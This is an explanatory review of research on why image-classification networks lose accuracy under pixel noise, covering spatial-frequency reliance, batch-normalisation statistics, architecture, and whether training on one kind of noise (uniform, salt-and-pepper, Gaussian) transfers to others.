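Vision scientists describe detail by the number of light-dark waves, or cycles, that fit across a picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide with 28 cycles, each cycle is eight pixels long. With 112 cycles, the pixels alternate between light and dark. Doubling the number of cycles is a step of one octave.

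Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which octaves of spatial frequency people and networks use to recognize objects. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise in one octave at a time, at up to four strengths. If noise in an octave makes an object hard to recognize, the observer depends on detail of that size. They tested 14 people online and 76 networks, and fitted a curve to each observer's sensitivity across the seven octaves.

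For people, the curve was one octave wide and peaked around 28 to 56 cycles. Earlier experiments had found a similar width for recognizing letters. The networks' curves were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide and extended to both coarser and finer detail, so noise that people could ignore still disturbed the networks.

A rough calculation shows how this could make pixel noise especially harmful to networks. Pixel noise has equal power in every wave, and most of the waves that fit into a picture are fine ones. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 15% of the noise's power lies between 28 and 56 cycles per picture, and 77% lies between 14 and 112. Phase-scrambled noise has about equal power in every octave, so roughly 14% of its power is in the narrower band and 43% in the wider one. If both kinds of noise had the same total power, an observer using only the narrower band would be exposed to about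 the same amount of each, while one using the wider band would be exposed to nearly twice as much pixel noise as phase-scrambled noise.

This fits the networks' greater difficulty with pixel noise. It doesn't explain why people find the cloud-like noise harder, though they may do so only because Jang and colleagues did not match the power of the two kinds of noise. The bands in the calculation also have sharp edges, unlike the measured curves.

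The human measurement also has a weakness. Participants viewed their own screens from whatever distance they liked, so some may not have been able to see the finest noise, which would make the human band look narrower than it is.

Subramanian and colleagues found that networks with narrower bands chose shape more often. Band width alone accounted for 29% of the differences in shape bias, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. They suggested that narrowing the band might make networks more robust, but left open whether one causes the other.

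Their results for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations complicate this explanation. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, often invisible to people, that an algorithm calculates to make a network fail. Engineers can make networks more resistant by training them on pictures changed in this way. Among the versions of ResNet-50 trained like this, the more resistant ones had wider bands, further from the human width.

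Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the causal claim directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started from networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them more resistant to adversarial perturbations. The more resistant of these networks relied more on the 28-to-56-cycle band (rank correlation 0.98) and also on very coarse detail. Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same reliance without the brain data by replacing 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions that kept only a chosen band intact and scrambled the phases of all other waves.

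Steering networks towards the human band did not make them more resistant to adversarial perturbations, and sometimes made them less so. Steering them towards coarse detail helped modestly, although it changed their reliance on different bands far more than the brain data had. Shao and colleagues concluded that the altered reliance is probably a result of learning more human-like features, and not the main cause of the resistance. The human band could still help against random noise, where networks benefit from avoiding the frequencies with most of the noise. But the result makes it less likely that choosing the right band is enough.

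### Statistics fixed on clean pictures

Noise may also leave the useful features intact but wrongly scaled. Many networks, including ResNet-50, use batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ. During training, the network calculates both from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards it uses fixed values estimated from the training photographs, which are clean.

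Suppose a filter's responses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on noisy ones. A response of 8 is only slightly high for a noisy picture, and normalisation with the right values would turn it into (8 − 5)/3 = 1. The fixed values from clean pictures turn it into (8 − 2)/1 = 6, far outside the range that the next layer received in training. This kind of shift affects all noisy pictures in a similar way, so it might also help explain why the networks gave the same answer to most of them.

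The remedy that Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested was to estimate the means and standard deviations again from distorted pictures. This requires no labels and leaves the network's weights unchanged. With only a few pictures, they blended the old and new values:

μ = (N/(N + n))·μ_train + (n/(N + n))·μ_new

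Here n is the number of distorted pictures, and N determines how much weight the training values get. They blended the variances in the same way.

Using all 50,000 test pictures for each distortion and severity raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2. Using eight pictures raised the accuracy to 48.6%, and using one lowered the mCE to 71.4. Errors fell on all 15 distortions, and the mCE improved in all 25 standard models tested, often by about 10 points.

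The gain shows that noise and other distortions had left at least some of the features intact, since rescaling cannot restore lost information. But ResNet-50 gets about 76% of clean test photographs right, so the new statistics recovered just under a third of the accuracy it had lost. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the distortions and severities together, the new statistics barely lowered the error rate, from 61.1% to 60.9%. People in the Tübingen experiments did well even with shuffled noise levels, so they can't have depended on seeing several pictures in a row with the same noise.

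Models first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures gained nothing from new statistics either, and the largest got slightly worse. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so much data had already removed the mismatch.

Batch normalisation cannot be the root cause. ResNet-50 versions without it scored an mCE of about 72, slightly better than the standard network's 76.7 but well short of the 62.2 that the standard network reached with new statistics. AlexNet and the original VGG networks, which failed badly in the early experiments, have no batch normalisation. Schneider and colleagues think that networks without batch normalisation suffer from the same shift but have no separate statistics that are easy to correct.

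### Architecture and feedback

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet test photographs with and without added Gaussian noise. They ranked the models by accuracy in each condition and counted how many places each one moved. Vision transformers tended to move up the ranking when noise was added if they divided images into larger patches or took smaller images as input.

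Places in a ranking can mislead, however. These are three vision transformers of the same size and training recipe, which differ in the width of their patches:

| Patch width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.8% | 73.5% | 27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.5% | 71.2% | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.7% | 65.3% | 327 |

The model with the largest patches climbed furthest, largely because it started so low. It was still the least accurate in noise and lost the most accuracy, 15.4 points against 12.3 for the model with the smallest patches. The evidence for smaller pictures is better. One transformer was right on 60.9% of the noisy pictures at a width of 224 pixels and on 54.9% at 384, although the 384-pixel version was more accurate without noise. In other pairs, the two sizes did about equally well.

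Kim and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet-50 on five smaller collections of photographs and found that larger filters in the first layer and smaller pictures both raised accuracy in noise. They proved that a smoothing filter of k by k pixels can reduce the power of the noise in proportion to 1/k². This is the same averaging rule as before, so a width of three cuts the power to a ninth and the standard deviation to a third. The proof assumes that the filter smooths, but training does not guarantee that a network will learn a smoothing filter. Shrinking a picture that is already noisy also averages neighbouring pixels, so some of the benefit then comes before the picture reaches the network.

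Networks also shrink the picture internally, usually by max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window. If noise with a standard deviation of σ is added to four equal responses, averaging them reduces the noise to σ/2 and introduces no bias, but taking the largest gives a value that is about 1.03σ too high on average. When Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling near the start of ResNet-50 with average pooling, accuracy in noise rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on photographs of aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on photographs of birds.

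Some network designs can handle noise much better than others. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a paper on visualising what networks have learned, compares two designs on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures, 20 from each of ten classes. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 63.0%, while that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 fell only from 96.0% to 91.5%. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced 10% of the pixels, the transformer still got 62.0% right, but ResNet-50 got 10.0%, the same score as a network that gave the same answer every time.

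Gaps this large are not due to chance, even with 200 pictures, but they don't isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer was also better on clean pictures, had first been trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, and was then trained on a different number of CIFAR-10 pictures. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, a transformer had the narrowest band of all 76 networks, which may partly explain the gaps.

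The brain also has connections from later stages back to earlier ones, which might help it clean up a noisy picture. Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, built a ResNet-18 that feeds its output back into its input over five rounds. They trained and tested it on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Without noise, it was right 41.83% of the time, compared with 36.31% for the same network without feedback. At the strongest noise, the scores were 27.80% with feedback and 26.04% without.

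The feedback network was more accurate at every noise level, but noise lowered its accuracy by 14 points and the ordinary network's by only 10. Calhas and Oliveira attribute the shrinking lead to both networks approaching random guessing. That seems doubtful, because guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Both networks had trained with noise, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would have kept a network trained only on clean pictures from failing in noise. Feedback in the brain may give people an advantage, but the Tübingen mask was meant to limit feedback, and people still did far better than the networks.

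### Which explanations are compatible?

The pooling and frequency explanations largely describe the same operation. Averaging along a row in groups of three pixels keeps about 80% of a wave with 28 cycles across a 224-pixel picture, a third of one with 56 cycles, and nothing of one with about 75. A network that learned to average would therefore also stop relying on much of the finest detail. The texture explanation adds that ordinary training does not teach networks to average, because the finest detail in clean photographs helps to predict the label. Average pooling and larger smoothing filters build some of this averaging into the network's design.

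The explanations conflict over whether a preference for shape makes a network robust. If it does, any training that increases the preference should help. Mummadi and colleagues instead expect a benefit only from the varied training pictures. Their view fits the evidence better. AlexNet, for example, has a relatively strong preference for shape but poor accuracy in noise.

There is also disagreement about whether noise destroys the features that a network uses or only puts them on the wrong scale. New statistics should restore nearly all the lost accuracy if the features are only wrongly scaled, and none if they are destroyed. They restored just under a third, averaged over all the ImageNet-C distortions, which suggests that both happen and that wrong scaling is the smaller part.

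Standard networks could have failed because of their design or their training, and the best evidence on this comes from two copies of VGG-19. Both have the same filter sizes, the same max pooling and no feedback, but noise grows through the layers of the standard copy and shrinks through the layers of the copy trained on noisy pictures. A better design can make a network lose less accuracy, but the original design could already remove noise with the right training.

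## Does training on one kind of noise protect against another?

Training on noisy pictures taught VGG-19 to remove noise, but a network may later receive pictures with a different kind of noise from the one it was trained on. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested how much training on one distortion helps with others. Their networks beat people on the distortions used in training, but a network trained on one kind of pixel noise did little better than chance on another.

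### Twenty networks and nine tests

Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks on the ImageNet photographs in the 16 categories from their experiments with people, about a fifth of the full training set. They trained every copy of ResNet-50 from random weights, with 16 outputs instead of 1,000. Some categories have many more photographs than others, so they made errors on pictures from small categories count for more.

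Each time a network received a picture, the program applied a new distortion, with its strength chosen at random from the levels used in the tests. For salt-and-pepper noise, a pixel's chance of turning black or white ranged from 0% to 95%. Before adding this noise, the program made the picture grey and cut its contrast to 30%, as it did for uniform noise.

The 20 networks had three kinds of training:

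- A1 to A9 trained on one kind of picture each: clean colour photographs (A1), grey photographs (A2), low contrast (A3), blur (A4), fine detail only (A5), phase noise (A6), rotation (A7), salt-and-pepper noise (A8) and uniform noise (A9). They went through the training set 100 times.
- B1 to B8 trained on uniform noise half the time and on one of the other eight kinds of picture the rest of the time. B9 trained on uniform noise alone. All nine went through the training set 200 times.
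- C1 and C2 trained on eight kinds of picture, also 200 times through. C1 never received uniform noise, and C2 never received salt-and-pepper noise.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested every network on all nine kinds of picture, each at one intermediate strength, and put the results in a matrix with one column per network and one row per test. If a network trained on the tested distortion, the cell shows how well it learned that distortion. In the other cells, any advantage over A1, which trained only on clean colour photographs, is transfer. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

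| Test | People | A1 (clean colour photographs) | Network trained only on this distortion | Best network that never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast cut to 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% | 79.1% (B4: uniform noise and blur) |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% | 29.9% (A3: low contrast) |
| Fine detail only | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% | 20.5% (B4: uniform noise and blur) |
| Phase noise | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% | 46.6% (A4: blur) |
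| Rotation by 90 degrees | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% | 43.3% (A2: grey photographs) |
| Uniform noise, width 0.35 | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% | 11.0% (C1: all but uniform noise) |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 20% of pixels | not tested | 6.1% | 79.4% | 13.6% (C2: all but salt-and-pepper noise) |

### Better than people, but only on the trained distortion

The specialists beat people in every test that people took, by margins ranging from 8 percentage points on clean colour photographs to 43 on blur. So ResNet-50 and ordinary training methods are good enough for each of these distortions, as long as the engineer knows in advance which one to expect. Geirhos and colleagues also found that the specialists no longer gave the same answer to most pictures, and instead spread their answers almost evenly over the 16 categories, even in noise so heavy that most of the answers were wrong.

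The year before, Dodge and Karam had also trained networks on noise or blur in their dog-breed experiment. Accuracy rose but stayed well below that of people. The networks had already been trained on clean photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the ten breeds, but their training on noise or blur used only 250 photographs. People could look at example pictures of each breed while they answered. In Tübingen, the networks were trained on far more photographs, and people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Whether a noise-trained network does better than people may therefore depend a good deal on how many noisy pictures it was trained on and on the viewing conditions.

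Some kinds of training did help with other distortions. Training on blurred pictures doubled accuracy on pictures with phase noise, from 23.3% to 46.6%. B4's 79.1% at low contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the uniform-noise pictures it was trained on already had reduced contrast. Other kinds of training reduced accuracy. The network trained on rotated pictures got 8.3% of the blurred ones right, compared with 21.1% for A1. The results in the last column of the table are also favorable, since they show the best of nine to 17 networks for each test.

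Transfer was weakest between the two distortions that look most alike to people:

| Training | Clean colour photographs | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour photographs (A1) | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise (A9) | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Uniform noise, twice as long (B9) | 11.2% | 89.8% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (A8) | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Uniform noise and clean colour photographs (B1) | 97.9% | 84.6% | 6.2% |
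| Both kinds of noise (B8) | 10.2% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| All but uniform noise (C1) | 95.5% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| All but salt-and-pepper noise (C2) | 95.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |

A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% in uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% in salt-and-pepper noise, which is what guessing would give. Training for twice as long raised accuracy in uniform noise by 9.5 points but did not improve it in salt-and-pepper noise.

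Adding other distortions to the training hardly helped either. C1 trained on salt-and-pepper noise and seven other kinds of picture, yet it was less than a percentage point more accurate in uniform noise than A8, which trained on salt-and-pepper noise alone. Limited capacity can't be the reason, because C2 got 71.5% right in uniform noise while also doing well on the seven other kinds of picture it trained on, even though only about one in eight of its training pictures contained uniform noise.

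The first column of the table shows that A9, the uniform-noise specialist, recognized only 8.1% of clean colour photographs and 9.8% of clean grey ones. One of its eight noise levels was a width of 0, so it had trained on many pictures without noise, but always in grey and at 30% contrast. Changing to full contrast was enough to make it fail. The specialists therefore handled little beyond the kind of images they had trained on, and their failure on other noise could in principle be part of the same problem.

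B1 was trained on clean colour photographs half the time and recognized 97.9% of them afterwards, but it still scored 6.2% in salt-and-pepper noise. A lack of clean photographs in training therefore explains why A9 failed on clean photographs, but not why training on uniform noise didn't prepare the networks for salt-and-pepper noise.

### What the training objective leaves out

Training adjusts the weights θ to make the following quantity as small as possible:

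E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_T [ L( f_θ(T(x)), y ) ]

Here x is a photograph, y its correct label, and T a distortion drawn at random from the training distribution, for example uniform noise of a random width. The network f_θ assigns probabilities to the possible labels for the distorted photograph, and the loss L is large if it gives the correct label a low probability. The two Es are averages over photographs and over distortions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) write the same objective for Gaussian noise in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*.

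The training objective includes only the distortions used in training. Suppose two networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise reach the same small loss on it, but one gets 80% right in uniform noise and the other 10%. The objective has the same value for both, so it doesn't favor the first. Transfer to uniform noise is possible, but the objective doesn't reward it.

Training a network on one kind of noise does not guarantee that it will recognize new photographs even in that noise, because the training objective averages only over the photographs in the training set. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports on a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. In that noise, the network correctly labelled 99.9% of its training pictures but only 77.5% of new ones.

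A network trained on pictures with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.15) correctly labelled 99.9% of its training pictures in that noise, but only 77.5% of new ones.

The same applies to the amount of noise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), networks did best on test pictures of a given corruption level if their training pictures had about the same level. Whatever their training, these networks did better on clean test pictures than on corrupted ones. A9 did the opposite, presumably because its clean test pictures also differed from its training pictures in contrast and colour.

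In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of the Tübingen paper, one reviewer called the overall conclusions unsurprising, since networks should be expected to do poorly on data they had not trained on. The formula supports this expectation. But the same reviewer was surprised at how well standard networks coped with grey pictures. Similarly, in the matrix, A1 got 87.8% of the grey photographs right after training only on colour ones. Networks do carry over some of what they learn, so the objective alone can't explain why they carried over almost nothing from one type of pixel noise to the other.

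### Two noises with the same variance

Two kinds of noise can be equally strong and still need different remedies. In an invented example, every pixel in a mid-grey area has the value 0.5. Uniform noise of width 0.3 spreads the values evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.3²/3 = 0.03. Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.12 leaves 88% of the pixels unchanged and turns the rest black or white, a shift of 0.5, with a variance of 0.12 × 0.5² = 0.03.

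Now suppose a network learns to replace every fully black or fully white pixel with the value of an intact neighbour. This removes the salt-and-pepper noise completely but does nothing to the uniform noise, because there no pixel is fully black or white. Training only on salt-and-pepper noise encourages the network to learn this rule and does nothing to encourage averaging.

The example explains why training on salt-and-pepper noise doesn't protect against uniform noise, but it doesn't explain the reverse. Averaging neighbouring pixels would be a sensible response to uniform noise, and averaging over a block of nine pixels cuts the standard deviation of either kind of noise to a third. If A9 had simply learned to average, it should have improved at least somewhat on salt-and-pepper noise.

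For uniform noise, the midpoint between the darkest and lightest pixels in a block is a better estimate than the average. With nine pixels and a width of 0.3, the midpoint has a standard error of 0.040, compared with 0.058 for the average. For salt-and-pepper noise, the midpoint is much worse than the average. A single black pixel in a block with a true value of 0.6 lowers the midpoint to 0.3, but the average only to 0.53. At p = 0.12, 68% of nine-pixel blocks contain at least one changed pixel. Accuracy figures can't establish whether the Tübingen networks learned anything like these two rules, but the rules show how a network could get better at one kind of noise without getting better at the other.

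The two noises were also about equally strong in the actual tests, with variances of 0.041 and 0.05 on a mid-grey pixel, so the failure to transfer is not due to one test being much harder. A9's training images also already contained fully black and white pixels, because clipping produced many of them in the heaviest uniform noise.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives a real example of an overly specific rule. A handwritten-digit network trained to resist adversarial perturbations seems to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but not large ones. When pepper noise affected each pixel with a probability of 0.2, the network got 27.5% of the digits right, while an ordinary network got 81.4%.

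In another example from the same paper, JPEG compression changes noisy pictures in a way people can hardly see. An Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise was right 57% of the time on uncompressed pictures with the heaviest Gaussian noise of ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 10% when the noisy pictures were JPEG-compressed, as they are in the benchmark's published files. Averaged over all five severities, the noise-trained network beat one trained without noise by 27 points on the uncompressed pictures and by less than 4 points on the compressed ones.

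### Specialists for noise and blur

Dodge and Karam found a similar lack of transfer between noise and blur a year before the Tübingen experiment (*Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). They took a VGG-16 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned copies of it, meaning they continued the training on new pictures. They added Gaussian noise to half of one copy's pictures, with a standard deviation of up to 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and blurred half of another's. The remaining pictures stayed clean.

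On 50 ImageNet classes, training on noise raised accuracy on noisy pictures, averaged over all noise levels, from 52% to 77%, but raised accuracy on blurred pictures only from 28% to 30%. Training on blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 28% to 67% and lowered accuracy on noisy pictures from 52% to 49%. Across these classes and three other collections of photographs, training on one distortion raised accuracy on that distortion by 20 to 39 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other by between −3 and +5 points.

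These specialists trained in colour, at full contrast, with many clean pictures and milder noise, so the unusual features of the Tübingen training can't be the only cause of poor transfer. But Dodge and Karam point out that noise adds fine detail to a picture while blur removes it, so poor transfer between them is easier to understand than poor transfer between two kinds of pixel noise.

Dodge and Karam's remedy was to combine three specialist networks, one for clean pictures, one for noise and one for blur. A small additional network assigns each specialist a weight based on the picture, and the final probabilities are the weighted sum of the specialists' probabilities. On the 50 ImageNet classes, the combination scored 78% on noisy pictures and 68% on blurred ones, compared with 77% and 63% for a single network trained on both distortions.

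The combination needs about three times as many weights as one network, so Dodge and Karam tried letting the experts share layers. Sharing the last, fully connected layers did not reduce accuracy. But when only the first block of layers could differ, accuracy fell sharply, from 76% to 55% on one collection. A network apparently needs changes in several convolutional layers to cope with a distortion, which agrees with what Jang and colleagues found in VGG-19.

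A combination of this kind covers only the distortions its experts were trained on. If an image contained salt-and-pepper noise, the weighting network would have to choose among three experts that had never trained on that noise.

### Can one train on everything?

Geirhos and colleagues concluded from their matrix that training on a distortion helps with that distortion but rarely with others. The number of possible distortions is unlimited, so a network can't be trained on all of them. Training on distorted pictures alone therefore can't make a network as robust as people. Such robustness is possible, since people cope with many distortions they have never come across.

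The argument depends on its first step, because an unlimited number of cases does not in itself prevent learning. The number of possible photographs of dogs is also unlimited, yet networks trained on some of them recognize new ones. Whether a network can learn from a sample of distortions depends on whether they have enough in common.

C1 and C2 are the most direct evidence that eight kinds of picture are too small a sample. But each was trained on only one kind of pixel noise, and Geirhos and colleagues left out only one noise or the other, never blur or rotation. Eight is also very few compared with the thousands of photographs from which a network learns what a dog looks like.

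Greater variety doesn't always help. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize traffic signs. One method they used was AugMix, which mixes several simple manipulations of the same picture to vary the training data. In the heaviest rain, the AugMix network got 29.7% of the signs right, while a network trained only on clear pictures got 57.9%. The AugMix network also did worse in heavy snow. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the training omitted the part of AugMix that encourages consistent answers, so the result may not hold for larger networks or the full method.

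### What the matrix can't settle

Each cell of the matrix comes from a single strength of distortion, which matters most for uniform noise. At a width of 0.35, the standard network already does no better than guessing. If salt-and-pepper training had doubled the width a network can tolerate, from 0.1 to 0.2, its score at 0.35 might still have been close to 6%. Geirhos and colleagues published curves over all strengths only for people, the standard network and networks trained on the distortion being tested. Their results rule out transfer strong enough to reach human performance, but a smaller benefit in milder noise is still possible.

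The B networks had twice as much training as the A networks, so a B network's advantage could come from the extra training rather than the second distortion. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, and the gain from A9 to B9 shows how large the effect of training time can be. The matrix also has only one network for each combination of distortions and training length, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret.

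No people took the salt-and-pepper test. Based on informal comparisons, Geirhos and colleagues expected people to do about as well as in uniform noise. That seems plausible, but the central comparison includes human measurements for only one of the two noises.

Training from scratch on grey, low-contrast noisy pictures may have made the specialists more specialized than necessary. A9's training included no ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning instead starts with a network that already recognizes objects in clean images and only has to extend that ability.

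Much of the noise was also very heavy. Two of the eight widths of uniform noise were 0.6 and 0.9, far above the 0.35 at which people already got fewer than half of the pictures right. At half of the salt-and-pepper levels, at least 50% of the pixels turned black or white. Such pictures show little of the object, so networks trained on them may learn tricks that work only for one kind of noise. The traffic-sign study gives some reason to suspect that training on heavy distortion can work less well than training on mild distortion. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that one of their methods reached 70.2% in the heaviest rain after training on mild rain, but 62.8% after training on heavy rain. For snow, however, training on heavier snow worked better. Rusak and colleagues, who found that training on milder Gaussian noise does carry over to other distortions, note that the Tübingen group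 had used "vastly higher noise severities".

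## Why did later experiments find that noise training does carry over?

Rusak and colleagues also worked at the University of Tübingen, and Matthias Bethge was a senior author of both their paper and the 2018 one. They too trained ResNet-50 on noisy pictures, but they started from a network that could already recognize objects, kept half of the training pictures clean and searched for the best amount of noise. Their network improved on 12 of the 15 distortions in ImageNet-C, although it had trained on only one of them.

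### One well-chosen amount of noise

The training adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²)

This is the same training objective as before, with Gaussian noise as the only distortion. δ contains a separate random number for every pixel and colour, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. "Clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. To keep the network accurate on clean pictures, Rusak and colleagues added noise to only half of the pictures in each batch, the small group of pictures the network processes before each adjustment of its weights.

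They began with a publicly available ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and continued its training for 30 to 90 passes, at first with weight adjustments as small as those at the end of its original training. The best value of σ was about 0.5, or half the distance from black to white. This is heavier than the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which has a σ of 0.08 to 0.38. At 0.5, about 32% of the colour values in a mid-grey area end up at 0 or 1.

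Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed (from 76.1% to 75.9%). The three kinds of noise in the benchmark account for about six of the ten points gained. On the 12 other distortions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The standard network is 34 points less accurate on these distortions than on clean photographs, so noise training recovered about a seventh of the loss. It helped considerably with pixelated pictures (from 45% to 55%) and very little with snow (from 33% to 35%), and accuracy in fog fell from 46% to 44%.

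The results for other kinds of pixel noise conflict most directly with the 2018 results. Accuracy on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57%. The researchers also gradually increased the noise in each picture until the network misclassified it. For the median picture, the standard network failed when uniform noise changed the colour values by about 0.10 (root mean square), and the noise-trained network failed at about 0.19. The figures for Gaussian noise were almost the same, so the protection carried over fully to uniform noise.

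Rusak and colleagues picked σ by comparing scores on ImageNet-C itself, which slightly inflates the final score. But they chose from only nine values, so this can hardly explain a ten-point gain.

They also tried drawing σ at random from the five values that ImageNet-C uses. This worked better on Gaussian noise (67% instead of 58%) but worse on distortions other than noise (45.2% instead of 47.1%). *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) seems to contradict this preference for a single value, since it describes networks that adapt too closely to the one σ used in training and so do much worse on other distortions. The two findings may be compatible, because half of the pictures in the Tübingen training had no noise, so the network wasn't trained on just one noise level.

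### Training against the most harmful noise

Gaussian noise may not be the pixel noise that harms a network most, so Rusak and colleagues built a second, very small network, the generator, which learns what noise to add. Training against adversarial perturbations, which are calculated for one picture at a time and can form patterns across it, had worked badly in their tests. One ResNet-50 trained this way scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below the standard one. The researchers therefore let the generator choose only how often each noise value occurs, and required the noise in each pixel to be independent of the noise in the others.

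The method, adversarial noise training, has four steps:

1. The generator takes random numbers from a bell curve and turns them into noise. Its filters cover a single pixel, which keeps the pixels independent.
2. The program scales the noise to a fixed total size, about that of Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.5, and adds it to photographs. An algorithm then adjusts the generator to make the classifier's loss as large as possible.
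3. The classifier trains on batches in which 50% of the pictures are clean, 30% contain noise from the current generator and 20% contain noise from earlier versions of it. Replaying the old noise keeps the classifier from forgetting how to deal with it.
4. After every third of a pass through the training set, a new generator, trained from scratch against the current classifier, replaces the old one. Otherwise the generator might get stuck on one kind of noise when a more harmful kind exists.

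In symbols, with φ for the generator's weights and p_φ for the noise it produces:

min_θ max_φ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with δ drawn from p_φ

The learned noise was more harmful than Gaussian noise, making the standard network fail on the median picture at a size of about 0.04 rather than 0.10. Gaussian training raised the limit for learned noise to 0.08, and adversarial noise training raised it to 0.25. For Gaussian noise, the limit was 0.19 after Gaussian training and 0.35 after adversarial noise training.

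The benefit for other distortions was much smaller:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C, all 15 distortions | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs only | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise without replay | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial noise, correlated over 3 by 3 pixels | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
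| The same, with repainted photographs | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Outside the noise categories, adversarial noise added only 0.6 points to what plain Gaussian noise achieved, and without replay it did slightly worse than Gaussian noise. Correlating the noise between neighbouring pixels helped with snow (39%, compared with 36% for independent noise) but not overall. AugMix did better than any noise training on other distortions, unless the noise training also included photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Training on noise thus works surprisingly well for such a simple method, but it isn't the best preparation for blur or weather.

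### Why two earlier papers found less

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* had reported a weaker effect the year before. The researchers trained an Inception v3 network from random weights and added Gaussian noise to each training picture, with σ drawn between 0 and 0.4. Noise training raised accuracy on the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed, from 38.8% to 42.7%. When the researchers applied the distortions themselves without compression, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, though they could not run three of the distortions. These averages exclude Gaussian noise.

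Rusak and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own recipe on Inception v3. With a σ of 0.4, accuracy on the compressed files rose from 41.6% to 49.5%, about twice the earlier gain. However, nearly all of the difference comes from the three kinds of noise, as the averages of the published figures show:

| Gain on the compressed files | Three kinds of noise | 12 other distortions |
|---|---|---|
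| *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* | 3.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Rusak and colleagues | 19.7 points | 4.9 points |

The two recipes therefore carried over to blur, weather and digital distortions about equally well. JPEG compression had removed most of the earlier network's gain on noisy images, and it is unclear why the later network performed so much better on the same compressed files.

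Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, found an even smaller effect. Their method adds Gaussian noise only inside a square patch at a random position and leaves the rest of the picture clean. They compared it with noise over the whole picture, again on ResNet-50. Lower mean corruption errors (mCE) are better:

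| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 76.4% | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| Gaussian noise over the whole picture | 75.6% | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Gaussian noise in a patch | 76.0% | 71.4 | 73.6 |

By the same measure, the network that Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise improved from 77 to 64 overall and from about 76 to 69 without the noise categories.

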